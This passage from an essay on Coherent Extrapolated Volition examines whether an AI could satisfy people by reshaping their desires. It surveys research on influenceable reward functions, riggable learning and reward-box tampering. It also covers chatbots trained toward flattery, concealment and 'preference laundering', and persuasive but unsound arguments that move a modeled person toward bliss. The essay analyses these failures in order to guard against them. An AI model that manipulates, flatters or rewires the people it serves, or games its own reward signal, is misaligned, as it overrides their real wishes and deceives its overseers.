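Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that CEV still defines the right answer as whatever humanity would want, so designers would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation before they could use it. They also worry about what people do agree on. About 30 percent of adults worldwide think that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and in some countries a majority do. The fixed standards that Kazeev and Phan propose, such as honesty, leave many legitimate disagreements open. In these cases, they say, no outside test shows that one side is right, and the AI should present the range of reasonable views. The dispute over hedonism is probably one of these disagreements,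 so the standards wouldn't settle what an AI should do with a galaxy.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that CEV treats people as black boxes. The AI watches them, simulates what they might want and acts on the result, and nobody can inspect the steps. In a moral graph, anyone can trace a winning value back to the people who proposed it. The researchers hope that a superintelligence could extend the graph with new values and arrows, which people would then check. Such checks would help if an AI announced that humanity wanted bliss, because Ines could look for the arrow that led there and ask who had agreed to it. But people can check only the steps they understand, so the method can't extend an argument as far as CEV is supposed to.

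Other proposals do not seek a single answer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the task as finding a way among many sets of values that partly overlap and sometimes conflict. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that some disputes are partly about which facts matter, so more facts won't end them, and holds that such conflicts should stay visible. This challenges Yudkowsky's hope that people who knew more would agree more. Ines and Allan could know the same facts about her daughter and still disagree about whether they count against the operation. *Positive Alignment* would let users and communities choose the goals their own AI systems pursue, and distinguishes guidance people have consented to from goals experts impose on them.

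*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys ways to put such ideas into practice. Developers can train several reward models (programs that score an AI's answers) and match each one to a different part of the population. A chatbot could then give Allan advice that suits a hedonist and Ines advice that suits a parent. Developers can also use AI to help groups deliberate and look for positions they share.

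This works well when each person can have a different answer, as is largely the case with voluntary wireheading, but less well for decisions that everyone has to share. Two people can't each use their own reward model to determine what happens to the same galaxy, so they would have to divide it, bargain over it or vote, and they would first need to agree on how to do that.

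## Whether wants could be shaped to be easy to satisfy

An AI that could change people's minds could also settle a dispute over a galaxy by making both sides want the same thing. Premise 4 says that an AI following CEV finds out what people would want and does not create wants that are easy to satisfy. The premise could fail if the AI altered living people's minds, or if it left people alone but skewed its model of them toward an easy answer when calculating what they would want.

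### Satisfying people by changing them

Someone who rejects hedonism may say instead that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a superintelligence told to satisfy human desires as fully as possible would rewire everyone's brains so that lying quietly on the ground satisfied them completely.

A planet-wide utopia for people as they are would score worse because one person's preferences are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict. People choose differently when someone rewords the same options, and no world can match both choices. Only one chess player can win a tournament, while any number of people can lie on the ground without getting in each other's way.

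Suppose Ines has 200 desires and the best world the AI can build satisfies 150 of them, for a score of 75 percent. If the AI leaves her only the desire to lie down, and she can lie down, she scores 100 percent. Scoring her by the number of satisfied desires instead wouldn't help, because the AI could give her a million desires as easy to satisfy as wanting the floor to stay where it is.

Muehlhauser and Helm mean desires that are actually fulfilled, not ones that people merely believe are fulfilled. The usual objection to the experience machine, that it deceives people, therefore doesn't apply to Ines, who wants to lie on the ground and really is lying there. She might not even enjoy it, if the AI changed only the circuits that produce wanting.

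The philosopher David Chalmers warned in 2010 against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An AI might understand that its job is to give people what they want, and still hand out the drug to make the job easier.

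Also in 2010, a hedonist on an internet forum recommended this kind of editing. He argued that people enjoy exploring and creating because of what these activities do in the brain, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could produce the same enjoyment directly with less energy. He concluded that the AI should make as many beings as possible and keep them all in bliss. If anyone objected, the AI could change their preferences until they wanted bliss too, so they wouldn't feel bad for long.

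The hedonist in this argument thinks bliss is good whatever anyone wants, and would change people's preferences only to spare them some distress on the way. One reader answered that people have no reason to build a world they don't value now, even if they would value it afterwards. Another said that if he were about to fall off a cliff, he would want someone to pull him back, not to alter their own brain so that they believed they had. Neither reply would persuade someone who thinks that only feelings matter, but both describe how most people judge a plan to change what they want.

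### Arneson's pill and the bare person

In 2006, the philosopher Richard Arneson described such a change from the point of view of a hypothetical man deciding whether to make it. The man is married to Sam, loves his family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately erase these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He can be sure that these new desires are easier to satisfy and that he will be more satisfied over his lifetime.

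If satisfaction is all that matters, he should take the pill. John Rawls objected in 1982 that theories of this kind turn people into "bare persons", who would drop any loyalty or conviction as soon as a different one promised more satisfaction overall. It is hard to see how someone like that could love Sam. A hedonist can reply that some people might be happy to be bare persons. That is true, and CEV would let them say so, but it implies nothing about people who wouldn't be happy that way.

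One reply to the case for the pill is that nobody can compare the two lives, because the desires in them are too different. Arneson pointed out that we would then have no reason to be glad or sad, for a friend's sake, if the friend swallowed the pill by accident. We would also have no reason, for Ines's sake, to stop an AI from giving it to her.

Brian Barry and Krister Bykvist have discussed another answer, that there is reason to satisfy the desires people have but no reason to create new desires just to satisfy them. Suppose Arneson's present desires are 80 percent satisfied, and that after the pill they would be 10 percent satisfied while his new ones were 95 percent satisfied. On this view, the drop in satisfaction of his present desires counts against the pill, and satisfying the new ones can't make up for it.

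This rule gives the right result for the pill but seems too strict about ordinary life. A girl who has never heard a violin has no desire to play one, and under the rule, there is nothing good in her coming to love it. CEV is more flexible because it can count a new want if the person would, on reflection, wish to acquire it. Ines might well wish to love music, but she is much less likely to wish to stop loving her daughter.

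### Wants that circumstances have already shaped

Basing the calculation on people's minds as they are has a drawback too, because circumstances have already made many people easy to satisfy. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a desire that has shrunk to fit what is available. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Ines may have wanted to be a nurse when she was eighteen, found that nobody would pay for the training, and stopped wanting it.

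*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on feminist and critical race scholarship to argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much care they think they owe others, how readily they obey and whether they speak up for themselves. An AI that took wishes formed this way at face value would preserve the inequality that produced them. In medicine and elsewhere, institutions sometimes treat changing a distorted preference as protecting a person's agency.

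CEV should do better here than a machine that simply follows orders, because it would act on what Ines would want if she knew more, including that she could have been a good nurse. But it is dangerous to dismiss a preference as merely adaptive, because a hedonist could do the same to preferences for things other than pleasure. People have never been able to have permanent bliss, and they came to praise effort, loyalty and even some kinds of suffering. Perhaps they came to value these things only because bliss was out of reach.

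One could test whether a want is adaptive by asking whether it survives when the better option becomes available. The fox would presumably eat the grapes if someone handed him a bunch. Ines's love for her daughter doesn't look adaptive, because she never settled for her daughter as a substitute for bliss. Her admiration for people who work through back pain might be. But the operation would be an odd way to cure an adaptive preference, because it would give her a more complete one, leaving her wanting exactly what she had and nothing else.

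### Which version of a person keeps the score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when an AI can change the person it is trying to satisfy. The standard model of a decision-maker contains states of the world, actions, the probabilities that link them, and one reward function that scores the results. The paper adds a variable, *θ*, for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change *θ*.

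In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. As he is now, he would score this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further dose at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them over *H* steps, turning him and keeping him that way earns

−100 + 100(*H* − 1),

which is above zero whenever *H* is greater than 2. An AI that plans three steps ahead will therefore turn him, and one that counts only his final opinion will do so even if it plans just one step ahead. An AI that uses his original scores throughout will leave him alone.

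The mathematics doesn't show which version of Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a teacher might get a boy who hated reading to enjoy it. Bob's case is objectionable because of how the change happens, which the numbers don't represent.

The same differences appear if we give Ines's options made-up scores out of 100. Her present wants are the ones she has on a Friday night at the end of a bad week.

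| What the AI does | Present wants | Wants she would have afterwards | Extrapolated wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her life as it is | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Treats her back and finds her a shorter shift | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Gives her the operation she asked for | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Rewires her to want only to lie on the ground | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An AI that goes by Ines's present wants performs the operation. For one that goes by her later wants, the operation and the rewiring tie, and it would probably choose whichever took fewer resources. Treating her back scores highest only in the last column. The 10 in that column represents premise 2, and it would be much higher if reflection led Ines to hedonism.

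The rewiring scores 0 in the last column, and carrying it out wouldn't raise that score, because the AI extrapolates from Ines's mind as it is before anyone alters it. Yudkowsky insisted that the calculation has to start "from the foothills of your current self". Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar remedy for an AI that tampers with its own reward. An AI whose task is to get high scores from a box will try to take over the box. If it instead uses the box as it now is to score each plan, plans for taking over the box get low scores. CEV uses people's present minds as the box, so it avoids the simple version of the problem.

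### When the AI should read people's minds

This protection depends on when the AI consults people. Yudkowsky expected humanity's extrapolated volition to change as people grew up and made more decisions. The AI would then have to consult people again after they had lived with it for years. If its help happened to weaken Ines's attachment to her daughter by 2 percent a year, about 36 percent would be left after fifty years (0.98⁵⁰), and each new consultation would start from the weaker attachment.

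Using the first reading forever would prevent this, but it could also hold people to bad preferences. If the AI first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and will turn him back if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences when he approved of his own unhealthy habits of thought, and goes on encouraging those habits after he might have begun to doubt them. CEV is less rigid because it allows for growth in the model even if the AI reads the real person only once, but any flaw in that single reading would be permanent.

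Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a "privileged reward", meaning the designers pick one set of preferences as correct and score everything by it. They warn that even this can lead an AI to change people so that they oppose the chosen preferences. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, but he then hates it. By the AI's standard, it should still keep him writing for the rest of his life.

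Ines's extrapolated self could do something similar to her by wanting her to become a braver person than she can bear to be. An AI that served an extrapolated wish for bliss could do the reverse, leaving her delighted with a state she would have condemned under her starting values. What happens in both cases depends on how good the chosen standard is, and can't be determined from how Ines feels afterwards.

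The most cautious rule Carroll and colleagues propose allows the AI to act only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This blocks the operation, because Ines as she is now would object, but it also blocks nearly everything else. A superintelligence could presumably turn Ines into someone who hated having a healthy back, and that possible Ines's objection would be enough to block her treatment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the rule permits only inaction. They compared eight ways to score changing preferences and found that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

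### A learner that chooses its teacher

An AI can also shape people's wants while it is still learning what they are. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces this problem to the values an agent already has while it is learning its values from people, which give it a reason to influence what it learns.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. A child who learns to want to be a banker can earn a reward of 10, and one who learns to want to be a doctor can earn 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the learner's choices change what it can expect to learn.

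A riggable learner may even act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though a future banker and a future doctor would both have been better off without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabeling the possible goals can turn any riggable process into one that wastes reward in this way.

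A process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions cannot change the reward function it expects on average. An unriggable learner can still make its goals easier to satisfy. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and that its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it plays white with the goal of black winning, or the reverse. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. To prevent this, the process has to be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that what the learner learns depends only on facts about the world outside its control.

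They also ran a version of the career problem on a small grid, with a pile of money, a stethoscope and the two parents on different squares. Each step subtracted 0.1 points. When both parents would have said "doctor", the riggable program avoided them. Until it asked a parent, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the money and calculated its score as 4.9 points. Its score was −0.1 by the answer either parent would have given. A program with an uninfluenceable version of the same process went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

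For the AI that models Ines, bliss plays the same role as the banker's career. It is easy to supply and, once supplied, satisfies her completely, while a good life with her daughter takes continual work. If the AI got credit for satisfying whatever wish it attributed to her, it would have a reason to choose the lessons, or the order of lessons, that led her to want bliss. It would also have a reason not to look closely at evidence that she wanted something harder to provide.

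Yudkowsky's design is meant to prevent the AI from shaping wants to be easy to satisfy. He wanted the programmers to make a person's volition "a question of simple fact", which the AI can estimate but not alter. In later terminology, the process would be uninfluenceable. This works if there is a fact to find. But when Ines's answer depends on the order of her lessons, no fact about her makes one answer correct until somebody chooses the order.

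Armstrong and colleagues have a general method for such cases. They compare three instructions about a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An AI told to maximize whatever was in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its goal. An AI told to maximize whatever will be there in an hour can choose its goal by changing what is written. An AI told to maximize what *would have been* there in an hour if nobody had switched it on can't affect its goal either, because nothing it writes changes what would have been there.

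Applying this to CEV would mean asking what people would come to want in a world without the AI. That world might be a poor guide, because people might destroy themselves in it or drift into bliss by accident, as in the forecast Yudkowsky warned against. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI limited to the changes people would have gone through anyway can't help anyone grow beyond them.

The method also needs a default, which is what the AI would have done if it had not been trying to influence the answer. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so whatever she said became correct by definition. In Ines's case, the default would be a fixed order of lessons. The AI could then no longer influence the answer, but the programmers could, because they would write the default.

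Armstrong and colleagues also note that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance. Yudkowsky planned for an AI that stops and calls a programmer when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. If the AI could predict which programmer would answer and what they would say, it would be in the same position as the child.

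### Arguments that persuade without being sound

An AI that never touches anyone's brain could still talk its model of Ines into wanting bliss. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what happens to our standards when a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing become the same thing. People approve of such conversations and condemn brainwashing. They can tell the two apart at present because nobody can overturn most people's convictions in ten minutes, but a superintelligence might be able to. The modeled Ines would have a great deal of conversation under both "thought faster" and "had grown up farther together", so someone has to decide what it may contain.

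Asking Ines afterwards whether the argument was good won't help much. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had originally picked a solemn face. If people can defend a choice they never made, Ines will surely be able to defend bliss once she has been persuaded.

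Commercial chatbots already raise this worry. Companies train them on users' judgments of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues compare to counting only a person's final opinion. The training can reward flattery, false authority or hiding information, as long as the user ends up pleased. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends fitting models to individual users but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve someone's wishes while gradually moving them toward its own ends. A detailed model of the person's mind makes this easier, and CEV requires such a model for everybody.

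An AI following CEV has no product to sell, so it lacks the usual motive for shaping people's wants. The danger would come from the number of arguments it searches through. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a sufficiently rich set of options is bound to contain some that work against whoever is choosing, and the set of all possible arguments is very rich. If the AI looks for the arguments that change Ines's mind most, it may find a few that mislead her the way an optical illusion does.

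One proposed remedy is quantilization, choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set rather than taking the top item. If the average error in the set is *c* and the AI chooses from the best fraction *f*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. For example, if the arguments about bliss that come up in honest discussion among people mislead a listener by an average of half a point on a 100-point scale, choosing from the most convincing tenth limits the expected error to 5 points. Choosing from the most convincing hundredth raises the limit to 50, which is too high to be useful. The AI should therefore model Ines hearing good ordinary arguments instead of the most powerful ones it can devise, but it might then miss a great moral truth that is hard to express. Somebody also has to specify the trusted set.

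Requiring accuracy would also help. *Position* observes that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence, since a person can't know more by believing false things, and that people today can check factual claims against the world. The requirement would exclude an argument based on the false claim that Ines's daughter won't miss her, but not one that uses only true statements, chosen and arranged so that Ines no longer minds.

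*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes a related failure, in which someone exploring a possible future becomes so enamored of it that they overwrite their objections. The remedies it lists include staying close to the starting point and working out in advance what a bad result looks like. Yudkowsky's measure of distance helps with the first. The second is closer to the explicit ban he refused to write, although designers could instead use it just to decide where to check most carefully for errors.

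### What the programmers decide without meaning to

Even without trickery, the procedure would need a stopping point. It would revise itself until the people it modeled would choose the procedure that had produced them. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could survey the possible end points and consider what humane philosophers would think of the whole range.

He wasn't worried about accidental influences on this outcome. He wrote that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might change humanity's future, and that the novelist Greg Egan first made him think about volition in this way. He proposed rolling thirteen dice to get the random numbers the program would need. Accidents like these don't matter much to the argument, because they are as likely to push the result away from bliss as toward it.

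A rule that ends extrapolation once reflection stops changing a person's values could consistently push the result toward bliss. Someone who loves philosophy, justice or her daughter will keep finding reasons to revise her opinions, but someone in permanent bliss won't. *Values determined by “stopping” properties* presents the lotus-eaters of Greek legend as people who followed hedonism to its logical conclusion. It also describes an imagined version of CEV in which a fairly altruistic being improves itself by rational steps until it destroys all life.

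Suppose the modeled Ines has a 3 percent chance of adopting permanent bliss in each round of reflection, and never leaves it once she does. After fifty rounds, the chance that she has adopted it is 78 percent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Programmers who told the AI to continue until the answer stopped changing would therefore favor bliss, even if they had no opinion about it. They could reduce the effect by limiting the number of rounds, or by not counting an answer as stable if it stopped changing only because the person lost the ability to reconsider.

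Researchers also have to decide which parts of the brain express what a person wants. Muehlhauser and Helm describe one system that plans toward goals and another that repeats whatever worked before. They suggest that the planning system may contain something like a consistent set of preferences, hidden by habits that people wouldn't endorse if they understood them. If so, researchers might be able to read a person's values directly from that system.

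If they are right, this would remove a lot of noise, including some of the cravings that favor bliss. But it could also remove attachments people never reasoned their way into. Ines didn't plan to love her daughter, and much of that love may consist of habits, such as listening for the front door at night. A programmer who classified all habits as errors would be making a judgment about Ines's values, while thinking it was only a matter of neuroscience.

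### Simplicity as a merit

Muehlhauser and Helm welcome the possibility that extrapolation will simplify people's values, partly because simpler values would be "more suitable for use in an AI's goal system". Yet the main reason to expect people to reject bliss is that their values are complex.

The complexity of a person's desires offers less protection against pleasure maximization the more extrapolation simplifies them. Suppose 50 of Ines's 200 desires rest on mistakes, such as her belief that no doctor can treat her back. Removing those 50 leaves 150 desires and a life she would recognize as her own. If extrapolation removes 199 and leaves only her desire for pleasure, her values would be extremely suitable for an AI's goal system, and an AI could satisfy them by maximizing her pleasure.

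Aiming for simplicity is therefore dangerous, even though simplicity that results from correcting errors is safe. A programmer who counted simpler output as an advantage when choosing between two procedures would lean toward the one that erased more. Muehlhauser and Helm don't propose using simplicity as a test, but their list of advantages could easily encourage someone else to do so.

### The search for agreement

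Seeking agreement is tempting in the same way. Yudkowsky did allow the programmers to try more than one plausible definition of "want" until one produced a coherent answer, though he considered this dangerous.

He set five limits on this search. It may favor a result only for its coherence. It must consider few alternatives. It must accept an answer that is coherent enough instead of seeking the most coherent one. The definitions must not create agreement where none exists, and a Last Judge must check that the answer makes sense. In his example, the AI would vary how far it extrapolated and try two orders of evaluation. If neither order worked, it would report failure.

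The trouble is that wants are easier to reconcile when they are simple and don't compete. In a mild example from Muehlhauser and Helm, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, but their desires might move closer together if both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists. Removing differences in this way, if taken much further, would leave people with little to disagree about and little to want. People can also widely agree on a world in which everyone keeps their own way of life, but that requires them to tolerate their neighbors, which bliss doesn't require.

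Suppose each definition has a 10 percent chance of producing agreement on bliss, a 5 percent chance of agreement on a varied future, and an 85 percent chance of no agreement. The AI tries independent definitions until one produces agreement.

| Definitions the AI may try | Chance of bliss | Chance of a varied future | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 9.3% | 72.3% |
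| 16 | 61.7% | 30.9% | 7.4% |

Trying fewer definitions is clearly safer, since the chance of bliss rises from 10 percent to more than 60 percent as the AI tries more. But a smaller search lowers that chance only by making the AI more likely to find no agreement. When it does find agreement, bliss is twice as likely as a varied future, whether it tried one definition or sixteen. Requiring the AI to look only for coherence can't correct this either, because bliss produces coherence so easily.

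It helps more to have the AI accept the first definition that produces enough agreement. If one definition yields 90 percent agreement on a varied future and another yields 99 percent agreement on bliss, an AI that maximizes agreement must choose bliss. An AI that needs only 85 percent agreement will choose the varied future if it tries that definition first. The programmers decide the order, so they should fix it before anyone knows which future it would produce.

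Yudkowsky described his example as testing one quantity and one yes-or-no choice, but the search looks larger when counted by candidates. If the AI tries eight distances with each of the two orders, it has sixteen candidates, the number of tries he told programmers to be extremely reluctant to make. His original limits would be stronger if they capped the total number of candidates and required the AI to report every one that failed.

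The ban on definitions that create agreement is the most important of the five and the hardest to apply. A definition that removes Johnny's and Abir's mistakes reveals agreement that already existed, while one that dulls their interest in religion creates it. Nobody could tell from the result alone which had happened, so the programmers would need a record of each want that disappeared and why. If Ines's love for her daughter was missing at the end, they could see whether she had lost it by learning something or the procedure had worn it away.

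Yudkowsky's last resort was to let the procedure fail, which programmers might find hard to accept. He thought that after three failed tries it might be better to continue, despite accusations of rigging the result, than to give up and let humanity perish. A team that believed a rival was about to launch something worse would be under great pressure to keep trying new definitions. After many attempts, it could come to see a world in which everyone wanted the same simple thing as a success.
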